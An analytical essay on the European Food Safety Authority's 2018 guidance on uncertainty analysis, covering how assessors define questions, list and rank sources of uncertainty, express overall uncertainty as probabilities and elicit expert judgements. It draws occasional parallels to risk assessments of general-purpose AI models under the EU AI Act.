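# The European Food Safety Authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis as a precedent for reviewing AI risk assessments

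## What EFSA's guidance requires, and of whom

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is the European Union's scientific adviser on food safety and on animal and plant health. Its expert panels assess risks such as those from pesticides, additives, food-borne bacteria and plant pests, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to do about them. In January 2018 EFSA's Scientific Committee, which develops the methods that all the panels share, published *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018). The guidance requires assessors in every case to name the sources of uncertainty they have identified and to characterise their overall impact on the conclusion.

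The EU's AI Act similarly requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess the large-scale risks of those models. A regulator who reads such an assessment needs to know how certain its conclusions are. In food safety, public scientists routinely have to answer that question, often against a deadline and often about products that a company wants to sell.

### Assessors and decision-makers

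EFSA advises EU institutions and member states but does not make decisions for them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the EU's general food law, established the authority and gave it the task of providing scientific opinions. Article 6 separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment must be independent, objective, transparent and based on the available scientific evidence. Risk managers must take the results into account but do not have to follow them. The law is still in force, and its current consolidated version, which includes amendments since 2002, dates from 1 January 2026.

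The guidance extends this division to uncertainty. *Assessors*, who produce a scientific assessment, are responsible for analysing its uncertainty. *Decision-makers*, who use the assessment, decide what to do in view of that uncertainty. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the long opinion that supports the guidance, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) take the principle from the Codex Alimentarius, the international code of food standards. They argue that judging how uncertain a scientific answer is takes scientific expertise, while deciding what that uncertainty means for policy involves economics, law and social values.

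Suppose a panel judges that there is a 10% probability that toddlers take in more of some contaminant than the safe level. The panel is responsible for that estimate, but the Commission and the member states decide whether 10% is tolerable or calls for a lower legal limit, a provisional ban or another year of measurements. Benford and colleagues are wary of words such as "negligible" and "concern" for the same reason. Each word combines a judgement about how probable the harm is with a judgement about whether that probability is acceptable, and assessors have no mandate to make the second.

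Assessors and decision-makers still have to talk to each other. If a question is ambiguous, the assessors should refer it back to the people who posed it. It also helps if decision-makers say beforehand how much certainty they need, so that the assessors know how far to refine their work. Decision-makers often can't say, because the certainty they need depends on costs and benefits that differ from case to case.

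In the guidance, *uncertainty* means every limitation in the knowledge available to the assessors that affects which answers to their question are possible and how probable each one is. Assessors are also limited when they cannot obtain or evaluate existing knowledge in the time they have. A question therefore has no single true uncertainty. Two competent groups may report different uncertainty about it, and one group may report less a year later.

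*Variability* is distinct from uncertainty. The concentration of a contaminant in rice varies from sack to sack, however much the assessors know about it. If laboratories have tested only twelve sacks, the assessors are uncertain about the average concentration and about how far the worst sacks exceed it. Testing another thousand sacks would probably reduce that uncertainty, though research can also reveal problems that increase it. Only a measure that changes the supply, such as a legal limit that keeps the worst sacks off the market, can reduce the variability. The distinction therefore matters to a decision-maker considering whether to pay for more research.

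The two are nonetheless connected, because the more the sacks differ, the more of them a laboratory has to test to estimate the average to a given precision. The question being assessed also determines how much of the variability the assessors need to describe. For acute exposure they need the spread of concentrations, because one heavily contaminated sack can cause harm. For exposure over many years they generally use the average.

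### How the guidance came about

EFSA's Scientific Committee first addressed uncertainty in one part of risk assessment, the estimation of dietary exposure, or how much of a substance people take in with their food. It adopted an opinion on the subject in December 2006 and published it the following month. The opinion recommended three tiers of analysis (qualitative, deterministic and probabilistic) and proposed a table for listing uncertainties. It "strongly encouraged" the panels to evaluate uncertainty systematically but did not require them to. Principles on transparency followed in 2009 and included the need to identify and characterise uncertainties in risk assessment generally.

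EFSA's web page *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* dates the mandate for the 2018 guidance to 2013. The mandate covered the whole of risk assessment. The committee widened the scope to every kind of scientific assessment that EFSA carries out, because some panels also assess benefits or efficacy.

EFSA published a consultation draft in June 2015. (The supporting opinion gives the date as June 2014, which looks like a mistake.) By then, EFSA had decided that uncertainty analysis would become unconditional for panels and staff after a trial period, and that the choice of method would stay open. Both decisions remained in the final text. Assessors were to "always aim to express overall uncertainty in quantitative terms", to the extent that this was "scientifically achievable".

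In the revised draft, which the panels began to test in March 2016, EFSA changed that wording to say that assessors should quantify the combined effect of as many of the identified sources of uncertainty as possible. This closed a loophole, because a reluctant panel could have taken "scientifically achievable" as permission to omit numbers whenever a full probabilistic model was out of reach. Benford and colleagues later interpreted the older phrase, which also appears in the Codex principles, more strictly, to mean that assessors may omit only what they cannot quantify by any method, however simple.

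Every EFSA panel, and every unit with scientific outputs, had to apply the draft to at least one assessment during the trial year. The draft had meanwhile grown from 219 pages to 274. Participants in the trial's closing workshop agreed that assessors needed something much shorter, so in January 2018 EFSA published two documents: a 39-page guidance built around flow charts for daily use, and a 282-page supporting opinion with the reasoning, methods and worked examples.

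### What is obligatory and what is not

The duties in the guidance differ in strength, and anyone who wants to borrow from it has to keep them apart.

Benford and colleagues require assessors to name the sources of uncertainty and characterise their overall impact on the conclusion, whatever the subject, method or deadline. Assessors must also report the result clearly and unambiguously, in a form that suits the decision-makers and any applicable legislation.

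The committee recommends that assessors quantify the combined impact of as many of the identified uncertainties as they can. A panel that has listed fifteen uncertainties can make one probability judgement about all fifteen together, without putting a figure on each.

If assessors cannot include an uncertainty in their probability, even approximately, they must document it and any assumptions they have made about it. They must also summarise it beside the quantitative result.

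The guidance allows any method, from a quick judgement by a few experts to an elaborate simulation, so long as the result meets the unconditional duties. Panels may also write their preferred options into their own procedures.

It is debatable how firmly the guidance recommends quantifying uncertainty. In their list of the main elements of an uncertainty analysis, Benford and colleagues describe the characterisation of overall uncertainty as a quantitative expression plus a description of any uncertainties left unquantified. They call it "necessary" in all assessments except standardised ones where nothing unusual has come up, and in the supporting opinion they write of a "requirement" to quantify. But their glossary defines an unquantified uncertainty as one that the assessors are unable to include in their probability "or choose not to include", which suggests a softer recommendation. The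 passages are most consistent if a panel may leave uncertainties out of its probability but has to explain, for each one, why it could not include it, which would make omission rather laborious.

During the trial, some participants suggested that uncertainty analysis was irrelevant to certain kinds of EFSA output. The committee considered their examples and rejected all of them. Its best argument is that if the people who asked EFSA a question did not care how uncertain the answer was, a guess would do just as well, and paying for a scientific opinion would be irrational. This seems right, but it shows only that every answer needs some statement of uncertainty. The committee has separate reasons for holding that the statement has to be a number.

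The committee also cited the law, but the legal basis for the requirement is weaker than the word "unconditional" suggests. Article 6 of the food law requires transparency. The committee itself interpreted this as a duty to state each assessment's uncertainty and how it affects the conclusion, so EFSA in effect imposed that duty on itself.

### The minimum for each type of assessment

How much work these duties involve depends on the kind of assessment. Benford and colleagues distinguish four.

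| Type | When it applies | The least the assessors must do |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | An accepted procedure covers every step, as is common for products that need authorisation | Check every part for uncertainties that the procedure does not cover. If there are none, state which procedure they followed and that they checked and found none |
| Case-specific | No accepted procedure exists, so the assessors plan the assessment themselves | Look for uncertainties in every part, make one overall probability judgement as far as they are able, and describe what remains unquantified |
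| Urgent | Time or resources are unusually short | List uncertainties as the work proceeds, check quickly for others, judge them all in a single step, and describe what remains unquantified |
| Development or revision of a standard procedure | Assessors will use the procedure in many later cases | Assess how probable it is that the procedure achieves the aim agreed with decision-makers, and document the analysis |

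For a standardised assessment, a sentence or two in the report can meet the whole requirement, but only because somebody analysed the uncertainty earlier. Chemical risk assessment, for example, often uses a default factor of 100 to allow for differences in sensitivity between animals and people and among people. Uncertainty about those differences is a *standard uncertainty* because the procedure already covers it, and later assessors need not re-examine it if the procedure was properly calibrated. A study that departs from the prescribed test guideline, or is badly reported, introduces a *non-standard uncertainty*. The procedure doesn't allow for this, so the assessors must evaluate its effect on the result case by case. If the non-standard uncertainties are substantial, the procedure may no longer be applicable, in which case the assessors need to do a case-specific assessment.

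A case-specific assessment can be as simple as one collective judgement. Benford and colleagues warn that this judgement becomes harder to make and more approximate as an assessment grows more complex or when it has several important uncertainties. In those cases, they recommend dividing the analysis into parts and combining the results.

Urgent assessments are not exempt either. EFSA sometimes has only weeks, days or even hours to answer a request. Assessors may then use less formal ways of reaching a probability, but their conclusion must reflect the extra uncertainty caused by the lack of time.

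The guidance is strictest about the development of new procedures, because panels will apply a procedure repeatedly without redoing the analysis behind it. Here too, assessors estimate the probability that the procedure will protect consumers, for example, to a stated extent, and decision-makers decide what extent is acceptable and what probability is high enough.

### What applicants owe

These requirements bind only EFSA. EFSA says it wrote the guidance for the experts on its panels and working groups, its own scientific staff, and organisations that do scientific work on its behalf. It adds that the guidance is relevant to the officials who use its advice. It does not list companies that apply for product authorisation among the intended readers.

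Even within EFSA, the rule took effect in stages. Under the plan announced in January 2018 in *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’*, general scientific areas would start that autumn. Regulated products such as pesticides, food additives and food contact materials would follow later, based on experience in the other areas. The areas most like an AI developer's situation, where a company has a product at stake, therefore came last.

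Companies mainly have to supply data, and the specific requirements depend on the law for their kind of product. Standardised procedures generally require studies that follow specified guidelines, and some also include criteria for when EFSA should ask the applicant for more information. For genetically modified (GM) food and feed, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013) lets an applicant omit required information if the nature of the modification or product makes it unnecessary, or if supplying it is scientifically unnecessary or technically impossible. The applicant must give reasons for the omission, and EFSA can still ask for additional information.

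In these rules, uncertainty is mainly a reason to require more evidence. In the regulation's recitals, the European Commission reports EFSA's view that a 90-day feeding study in rodents, where justified, is the main additional study for addressing uncertainties that arise during a safety assessment, despite its limitations. The Commission then concedes that it had not been possible to define precisely the level of uncertainty that would call for one.

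Applicants for GM products must themselves give some account of uncertainty. The rules define risk characterisation, the last step of a risk assessment, as an estimate of the probability and severity of harm that includes "attendant uncertainties". In at least some GM cases, EFSA has also expected the applicant to state the assumptions behind its risk assessment and the nature and magnitude of the uncertainties. These requirements are specific to the GM sector and separate from the 2018 guidance, which does not oblige applicants to work through its flow charts or to produce an overall probability with the unquantified uncertainties listed beside it.

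EFSA's experts, who have no product to sell, therefore carry out the uncertainty analysis of the final conclusion. A developer that assesses its own model under the AI Act both supplies the evidence and draws the conclusion about the risk.

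## Defining the question and listing the sources of uncertainty

A statement about uncertainty means little unless readers know exactly which question it concerns. Benford and colleagues therefore require every question in an assessment to be *well-defined*, meaning that someone could, at least in principle, determine the true answer in a way that would ensure the assessors agreed on it.

### A study that would settle the question

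Assessors test a question by describing an experiment, study or procedure that would answer it with certainty. The study does not have to be feasible. Nobody could weigh the whole population of the EU at the same moment, but everyone would accept the result as the mean body weight, so a question about mean body weight passes. In the supporting opinion, Benford and colleagues compare this to betting. People can bet on the final score of a match because the result settles the bet, but they can't sensibly bet on whether it will be a good game, because they may disagree about that afterwards.

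Assessors and decision-makers both have to agree that the hypothetical study would settle the main question. For a subsidiary question, such as how much rice toddlers eat, only the assessors need to agree.

Some properties are harder to define because nobody can observe them directly, such as whether a chemical is genotoxic (able to damage genetic material). Benford and colleagues define such a property by the official procedure for determining it, meaning the data that legislation or guidance requires and the criteria for interpreting them. This makes the question answerable but narrower, because assessors now estimate the probability that the chemical would meet the official criteria. How well those criteria predict real damage in people becomes a separate question about the procedure.

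Assessors also check the draft question word by word. They look for ambiguous words, such as "high", and for words that imply a management judgement, such as "safe". Suppose a draft opinion concludes that exposure to a contaminant is negligible even for toddlers with high rice consumption. "Exposure" could mean intake on one day or over a lifetime, from rice or from all food. "Toddlers" needs an age range and a region, and "high" could describe the top tenth of consumers or the top hundredth. "Negligible" includes a judgement about what is acceptable, which belongs to the decision-makers. It is also unclear whether the sentence describes the present or the situation after some new measure. A well-defined replacement would be:

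> Under current legal limits, does the 95th percentile of average daily intake of the contaminant from all food over one year, among children aged one and two in the EU, exceed 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight?

A large enough survey in a stated year would answer this question yes or no. The 95th percentile is the intake that 95% of these children do not exceed. Intake varies from child to child, but the percentile has a single true value, so the assessors can express their uncertainty about it without mixing in that variability. The choice between the 95th and the 99th percentile is not purely scientific, because it affects how many children the decision-makers set out to protect. If the decision-makers have not chosen, the assessors can answer for several percentiles and let them pick.

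Decision-makers ultimately care whether children become ill, but the new question concerns only whether intake exceeds a limit. Benford and colleagues say that assessors should ideally treat this gap as a further uncertainty, but may leave it out if they and the decision-makers agree that the answer about intake is a good enough basis for the decision. This agreement needs to be explicit, because a precisely worded question can easily give the impression that no gap exists.

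Panels that reason in prose have to meet the same standard. Any well-defined verbal conclusion answers a yes/no question, so assessors can attach a probability to it even if they made no calculations. When a request to EFSA is open-ended, such as for a literature review, the standard applies to the panel's conclusions rather than to the request.

Benford and colleagues consider it inappropriate to give a probability when assessors cannot define a question well enough, and they doubt that any scientific assessment is appropriate either. This is a reasonable rule for conclusions on which a regulator will act, but it is too sweeping as a claim about science, since research often begins with concepts that nobody can yet define properly.

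### Searching the inputs

Assessors start listing uncertainties while they plan the assessment, and they add to the list as they work. If they wait until the final week, the list will come too late to influence their choice of data or methods, and they will probably have forgotten some of the assumptions they made. In an emergency, assessors can brainstorm about each main part of the assessment in turn.

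The procedure is simple but laborious. Assessors divide the assessment into its main parts, such as exposure and hazard, and list every input to each part, including data, estimates, default values and expert judgements. They then check each input for the following types of uncertainty, and for any others they can think of.

| Uncertainty about inputs | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Could someone interpret the data or assumptions in more than one way? |
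| Accuracy and precision of the measures | How reliable was the instrument, laboratory method or questionnaire? |
| Sampling uncertainty | How large was the sample, and how did the researchers select it? |
| Missing data within studies | How many values are missing, and is there a pattern to the gaps? |
| Missing studies | Do the assessors have all the evidence they need, including any studies the law requires? |
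| Assumptions about inputs | What evidence supports the default values and standard scenarios? |
| Statistical estimates | Which uncertainties does the reported margin of error include? |
| Extrapolation uncertainty | Do the data concern the same people, place and time as the question? |

A confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty in an estimate, but it looks complete, so the entry on statistical estimates is easy to overlook. Suppose a laboratory has measured the contaminant in twelve sacks of rice and reports an interval around the average. The interval allows for another twelve sacks giving a somewhat different average, but not for the possibility that inspectors chose sacks they already suspected or that the instrument read too low. If all twelve sacks came from one country, the interval also leaves out the uncertainty in extrapolating to the rest of the EU.

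Assessors should use a *critical appraisal tool*, where a suitable one exists, for published studies and studies that companies submit. This is a checklist for judging the quality of a particular kind of study, such as a clinical trial. Some of these tools cover only internal validity, which is whether the study reached a sound result for the subjects it examined. Assessors then have to check external validity themselves, which is whether the result also holds for the people and conditions of interest.

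### Searching the methods

Existing appraisal tools deal mainly or entirely with inputs. An assessor who completes one for every study can therefore list many uncertainties carefully and still miss a serious flaw in the model that combines the studies. To prevent this, Benford and colleagues provide a separate list of the types of uncertainty that affect methods. Assessors apply it to each part of the assessment and then to how the parts fit together. Here too, they should look for types that are not on the list.

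| Uncertainty about methods | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | If other people developed the model, did they describe it fully? |
| Excluded factors | Does the assessment leave out anything that could matter? |
| Distributional assumptions | Does the assumed statistical distribution match the real pattern of variation? |
| Use of fixed values | Are single numbers suitable for quantities that vary or are uncertain? |
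| Relationship between parts | How well does the model or argument represent the real process, and what are the alternatives? |
| Evidence for the structure | What supports this way of setting up the assessment? |
| Handling of the literature | How did the assessors find, select and appraise studies? |
| Expert judgement | Where did the assessors rely on it, how relevant was the experts' experience, and did they agree? |
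| Calibration or validation | Has anyone compared the results with independent data? |
| Dependency | Would learning more about one uncertainty change the assessors' view of another? |

In the toddler assessment, a model that adds up the contaminant in rice, fish and vegetables but leaves out fruit juice has an *excluded factor*. If the assessors use one default body weight for all toddlers, one default portion size and one cautious figure for contamination, they are relying on *fixed values*. Each value may be sensible by itself, but the assessors also need to know how cautious the three are together. *Validation* could mean comparing the modelled intake with measurements of the contaminant in children's urine. Those measurements would have their own uncertainties, which the assessors would have to look for as they would with any other input.

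*Dependency* is the least intuitive type. If two untested chemicals have similar structures, evidence that one is toxic should make the assessors more suspicious of the other. Treating the two as independent would understate the chance that both are worse than expected. Benford and colleagues also give a statistical example, in which uncertainty about an average is linked to uncertainty about the spread. Suppose the concentrations in the rice follow a normal distribution. If the assessors discovered that the true average was far from the average of their twelve sacks, they would also have to consider it more probable that concentrations differ widely between sacks, since a small sample is more likely to be misleading when they do.

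### Finding uncertainties without classifying them

Assessors may find it hard to decide which category an uncertainty belongs to. If a survey report does not explain how the researchers recruited families, the problem could count as ambiguity, sampling uncertainty or extrapolation. Benford and colleagues advise assessors not to spend long on this. One input can have several types of uncertainty, and the same type can affect several inputs. The categories are meant to help assessors find uncertainties, and the later probability judgement depends on how much the poorly described survey could change the answer, whichever category it is in. Assessors should mainly avoid recording the same weakness under two headings and counting it twice.

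The supporting opinion mentions several classifications that are more theoretical, but the committee preferred a practical list. Unlike an unstructured discussion, the list requires assessors to consider types of uncertainty that would not otherwise have occurred to them. It cannot reveal uncertainties that nobody in the group can recognise, so the search must include people from every discipline involved in the assessment.

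At this stage assessors should include anything that might be relevant, even if they doubt it is, because some uncertainties turn out to be important only after further analysis. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, a page of its online tutorial, adds that assessors should document how they identified the sources and how they evaluated each one. A reader can then distinguish an uncertainty the assessors judged to be minor from one they never noticed.

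### What a standard procedure already covers

In a standardised assessment, assessors search only for non-standard uncertainties. The default factor of 100 is by convention the product of two factors of ten, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people. If rats show no harm from the contaminant at a daily dose of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, dividing that dose by 100 gives 0.5 micrograms, the limit in the question about toddlers.

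People may be three times as sensitive as rats to one chemical and fifteen times as sensitive to another, and the assessors don't know the figure for the contaminant they are assessing. The factor used to extrapolate from rats to people has to allow for both this variability between chemicals and the uncertainty about its extent. Measurement error in the rat study is also a standard uncertainty if the laboratory followed the prescribed guideline.

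Non-standard uncertainty can come from flawed studies or from doubt about whether the default applies, for instance because people break down the contaminant much more slowly than rats do. Even an unusually sophisticated study introduces it if the procedure does not provide for that kind of evidence.

The same gap in the data can be standard or non-standard, depending on how the assessors deal with it. If the procedure prescribes a specific extra factor when a particular study is missing, the assessors can apply it and treat the gap as standard. If they choose the extra factor themselves, they must treat the gap as non-standard and evaluate its effect.

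*Identifying uncertainties*, another page of EFSA's tutorial, states that both kinds of uncertainty can occur in any type of assessment. A case-specific assessment may use the factor of 100 for one step and new methods for everything else. Benford and colleagues recommend that panels write down which uncertainties each procedure covers and which others they often encounter. Without this record, later assessors have to guess what the procedure's designers intended it to cover.

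### How a procedure earns its exemption

Benford and colleagues use *calibration* to mean the analysis that allows later assessors to skip the standard uncertainties. The designers of a procedure first define its inputs, methods and outputs, and the class of products or problems that assessors will use it for. They then agree a *management objective* with decision-makers, which specifies what the procedure should protect, the size of the effects it should protect against, and the area and period that the protection should cover. They also need a measure of success, such as how often the procedure would pass a harmful product or reject a harmless one. Finally, they carry out a full case-specific uncertainty analysis to estimate the probability that the procedure will meet the objective.

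Suppose limits based on the factor of 100 are meant to be low enough to protect consumers for at least 95% of food additives. The designers might conclude that the procedure has an 80% probability of achieving this. Decision-makers would have to judge whether they can accept limits that are too high for up to one additive in twenty, and whether 80% is certain enough. If they say no, the designers can increase the factor, require more data or tighten the criteria for approval, and then repeat the analysis.

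The designers also have to consider how much room to leave for problems in individual assessments. If a factor of 80 would just meet the objective and they adopt 80, any appreciable non-standard uncertainty in a later case will bring the probability of success below the agreed level. If they round up to 100, a later panel may be able to tolerate a minor flaw in a study without abandoning the procedure. The seriousness of a flaw therefore depends partly on how cautious the procedure is.

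This is a sound justification for the exemption, but many procedures do not yet have it. Benford and colleagues acknowledge that many standard procedures developed over time and are accepted by convention. Because calibrating them all could take significant work, the committee allowed panels to keep using them in the meantime. Panels could start by quantifying particular uncertainties in each case, assuming the rest of the procedure was adequate, or wait until the procedure was next due for revision. The compromise is practical, but it weakens the claim that someone has already dealt with the standard uncertainties. An uncalibrated procedure is supported only by its long acceptance among assessors and decision-makers, which AI developers' much newer test procedures lack.

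### Ranking the sources

A thorough search can produce dozens of uncertainties, and assessors can't examine them all in equal depth. They rank them by how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the final answer. That contribution depends on how large the uncertainty is and how sensitive the answer is to it.

In the toddler example, suppose the best estimate of the 95th percentile is 0.40 micrograms per kilogram a day. A child at this level gets 0.32 micrograms from rice, 0.004 from spices and 0.076 from other food. The true figure for spices could be ten times the estimate, while the true figure for rice could be up to 50% higher than the estimate, or 0.48 micrograms. The uncertainty about spices is much larger in relative terms, but even a tenfold error would raise the total only to 0.436, still below the limit of 0.5. A 50% error in the rice figure would raise the total to 0.56 and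 change the answer from no to yes, so the assessors should spend their time on rice.

Early in an assessment, the ranking usually rests on expert judgement. The table that EFSA proposed in 2006 uses plus and minus signs to show the direction and size of each uncertainty's effect. Some later versions define the signs numerically, for example as an error by a factor of two to five. In a more elaborate method, NUSAP (Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree), experts score each input or assumption on the strength of its evidence and its influence on the result. Items with weak evidence and strong influence get priority. The committee has reservations about NUSAP because people may interpret its criteria differently and because the median of such scores may not mean much.

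Scores of this kind are useful for ranking but not for calculating a total, because the difference between "low" and "medium" may be much smaller than the difference between "medium" and "high". Benford and colleagues therefore advise against combining scores by a formula, matrix or fixed rule unless the assessors can explicitly justify their choice.

If the assessment includes a calculation, the assessors can use *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much the output changes when they vary each input. This works well for the rice and spice figures, but it doesn't show the effect of leaving out fruit juice or choosing the wrong kind of model. For that, the assessors have to repeat the calculation with a different structure. If they don't have time, they must allow for these effects when they judge the overall uncertainty.

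A decision-maker can't tell from an unranked list of forty uncertainties whether any of them could reverse the conclusion, and the assessors may spend as much effort on minor sources as on major ones. Benford and colleagues let assessors put only the most influential sources in the main report if the complete list is available elsewhere, for instance in an annex. They recommend analysing the larger uncertainties separately and combining them by calculation, because people are poor at combining probabilities in their heads. Assessors can leave the smaller ones for the final judgement of overall uncertainty. They consider the whole list again at that stage, so the early ranking can be rough.

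## Expressing overall uncertainty as a probability

Once assessors have listed and ranked the uncertainties, they have to state their combined effect on the conclusion. Benford and colleagues want this statement to be a probability, mainly because words are ambiguous. One member of a working group may call the uncertainty "low" and mean a 2% chance that the conclusion is wrong, while a colleague who agrees may mean 20%. If both write down numbers, they discover the disagreement and have to discuss it.

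Decision-makers also need numerical probabilities when they have to compare two uncertain quantities. Suppose the estimated exposure is 10 and the estimated safe dose is 20. A decision-maker needs to know the probability that the true exposure is above the true safe dose. If the assessors report only "moderate uncertainty", the decision-maker has to guess that probability, perhaps without noticing, even though the assessors know the evidence much better.

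A probability here measures how certain the assessors are. For a yes/no question, 50% means they consider both answers equally likely, and 75% means they consider yes three times as likely as no. This is the *subjective* or Bayesian view of probability. On the *frequentist* view, probability describes only variation, such as how often a coin lands heads. Benford and colleagues chose the subjective view because frequentist probabilities cannot be used to express doubts about data quality, or about whether a result for one country holds for another.

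The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave subjective probability a practical definition in 1937. Suppose a contract pays one euro if the toddlers' 95th percentile exceeds the limit, and nothing otherwise. If an assessor considers 20 cents a fair price for it, her probability that the percentile exceeds the limit is 20%. If she would instead pay 60 cents for this contract and 60 cents for one that pays a euro when the percentile does *not* exceed the limit, she would spend €1.20 to receive €1. To avoid such guaranteed losses, her prices have to obey the rules of probability, so she can use those rules to combine her judgements.

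### The approximate probability scale

Assessors often find it easier to give a range than an exact probability. A range such as "less than 5%" means they think their probability would fall inside it if they took more time to work it out. Benford and colleagues recommend a common scale of nine ranges for all of EFSA's work.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
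| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Almost certain | 99–100% |

Assessors should choose a range by its percentages and ignore the verbal terms until they report the result. When they use a term, they must print the range beside it, as in "likely (66–90% probability)", and they must not use the term for any other range. They can combine neighbouring ranges, choose a range of their own or give an exact probability. They can also choose "more likely than not", which covers everything above 50%.

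Assessors who feel very uncertain can start with the whole probability scale and cross out the ranges they don't find credible. If they can't cross out any, their probability is 0–100%, and they should report the answer as inconclusive or unknown.

The scale applies to uncertainty, not variability. A panel may use it for the probability that the 95th percentile of intake exceeds 0.5 micrograms, but not for the share of toddlers who exceed that intake. Otherwise a reader could misread "very unlikely (5–10%)" to mean that one toddler in fifteen is at risk.

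EFSA adapted the scale from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's "likely" covers every probability above 66%, whereas EFSA's covers only 66% to 90%. Benford and colleagues made the change because experts are sometimes sure that a probability is not above 90%, as happened in EFSA's assessment of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They also replaced the IPCC's "virtually certain" and "exceptionally unlikely", which they considered too strong for probabilities of 99% and 1%. EFSA's public topic page on uncertainty shows an older scale with seven steps and different labels, which is another reason to rely on the percentages rather than the labels.

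The IPCC and EFSA also disagree about when to quantify uncertainty. The IPCC advises doing so when the evidence is robust, the experts largely agree, or both. EFSA allows assessors to give a probability for any well-defined question, whatever the state of the evidence. If the evidence is weak, they can give a wider range.

Printing numbers beside the words makes readers interpret the words more consistently, according to research that Benford and colleagues cite, but it doesn't remove every misunderstanding. Karl Teigen of the University of Oslo gives examples in *International Conference on Uncertainty in Risk Analysis* (2019), the abstracts of a meeting that the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) organised with EFSA. "It is likely" directs attention to the event happening, and "not quite certain" to its not happening. The wording of a range has the same effect, since "more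 than 10%" sounds like a warning and "at most 30%" sounds like reassurance, even if both describe a range of 10–30%.

### Obtaining probabilities from experts

Where suitable data exist, assessors should analyse them statistically, but they still need some judgement to interpret the result. A 95% confidence interval from the twelve sacks of rice does not cover every uncertainty about the average, so the assessors may be less than 95% certain that the true average lies inside it.

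Such judgements are prone to well-known biases. People tend to be over-confident and give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. In a group, one or two members can dominate, and reaching a consensus can make everyone too sure of it. *Expert knowledge elicitation* is a family of procedures for obtaining probabilities from experts while limiting these biases. EFSA published guidance on the formal methods in 2014, and the 2018 guidance also allows several quicker methods.

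In the least formal approach, a working group discusses the evidence in an ordinary meeting and agrees on a probability with little or no specialist help. A semi-formal elicitation follows a shortened protocol under a trained leader. It protects against bias better than a group discussion but less well than a formal elicitation, partly because the organisers choose the experts less systematically.

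In a formal elicitation, the organisers select the experts, who may come from outside the panel and may include people with practical knowledge of food production. Each expert then gives a few points of a probability distribution. For an average concentration, an expert might judge that the true value is equally likely to be above or below 6 mg/kg and has a 5% probability of exceeding 11 mg/kg. The organisers combine or reconcile the answers, fit a complete distribution and show it to the experts, who can object if it implies something they don't believe. This takes considerable time and money, so Benford and colleagues recommend using quick methods to find the most influential uncertainties and reserving formal methods for those.

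Every method, however quick, requires a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence and a record of the reasoning. The assessors publish the experts' names and judgements, but not who made which judgement. If the experts still disagree after discussion, the report should reflect their disagreement, because a compromise that none of them believes would hide part of the uncertainty.

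When EFSA adopted the 2018 guidance, it lacked some of the elicitation methods on which the guidance relies heavily. As Benford and colleagues acknowledge, the 2014 document does not describe how to elicit probabilities for yes/no questions, approximate probabilities or dependencies between uncertainties. The committee recommended that EFSA develop these methods.

#### How good are the experts' probabilities?

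Experts are *well calibrated* if events they give a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for fifty quantities, and somebody later measures them all. About 45 of the true values should fall inside the ranges. If only 30 do, the expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time.

EFSA can seldom run this check on its own assessments, because in many cases nobody will carry out the study that would settle the question. The panel that gives a 20% probability about the intake of all European toddlers will probably never find out whether the true percentile was above the limit. Even if it did, one answer would show very little about whether 20% was a good judgement.

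Researchers test experts on questions with known answers. The Classical Model, a method for combining judgements, gives more weight to experts who have performed well on similar tasks. Another procedure, the IDEA protocol, has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In abstracts published by BfR, Victoria Hemming, Anca Hanea and Mark Burgman report, without giving figures, that this protocol improves judgements even when all experts have equal weight, and that weighting by performance can improve them further. They also warn that organisers who misunderstand a scoring rule may reward the wrong skill.

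Depending on the scoring rule, an expert who wants a high score may have a reason to exaggerate. Under a *proper scoring rule*, experts do best on average by giving their real probability. In one common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an expert believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she states 90% to look decisive, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Ullrika Sahlin of Lund University has presented computer games that use such rules to let players practise expressing uncertainty.

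Researchers disagree about how much evidence of this kind EFSA needs. Ragnar Löfstedt and Frederic Bouder, who study how institutions handle risk, called in 2017 for "evidence based" uncertainty analysis. Sahlin and Troffaes, in *A note on EFSA's ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty*, replied that logical arguments and mathematical consistency are also evidence that a procedure works. They asked whether case studies are necessary when the logical case is good. This is convincing for the methods of calculation, but logic can't show that experts who say "less than 10%" are right nine times out of ten, and no calculation can correct for it if they aren't.

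### Adding probability bounds

The simplest way to combine the larger uncertainties by calculation is *probability bounds analysis*. Benford and colleagues illustrate it with a model that multiplies the concentration of a substance in food by the amount of food eaten. Each input is a quantity with one true but unknown value, such as an average, and the experts have made two judgements:

- The probability that the concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg is less than 10%.
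- The probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day is less than 5%.

Multiplying the two thresholds gives an intake of 2 mg a day. The probability that intake exceeds this is less than 10% + 5% = 15%.

The percentages add because an intake above 2 mg requires at least one of the inputs to exceed its threshold. If the concentration is at most 10 and consumption at most 0.2, their product cannot be more than 2. Call the two overruns A and B. The probability of at least one is

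> P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term cannot be negative, so the probability of at least one overrun is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities.

The 15% limit holds however the two uncertainties are related. If they were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. It would be half a percentage point lower because that is the probability of both overruns happening together, 0.10 × 0.05. Assuming independence would therefore lower the limit very little, and the assumption might be wrong.

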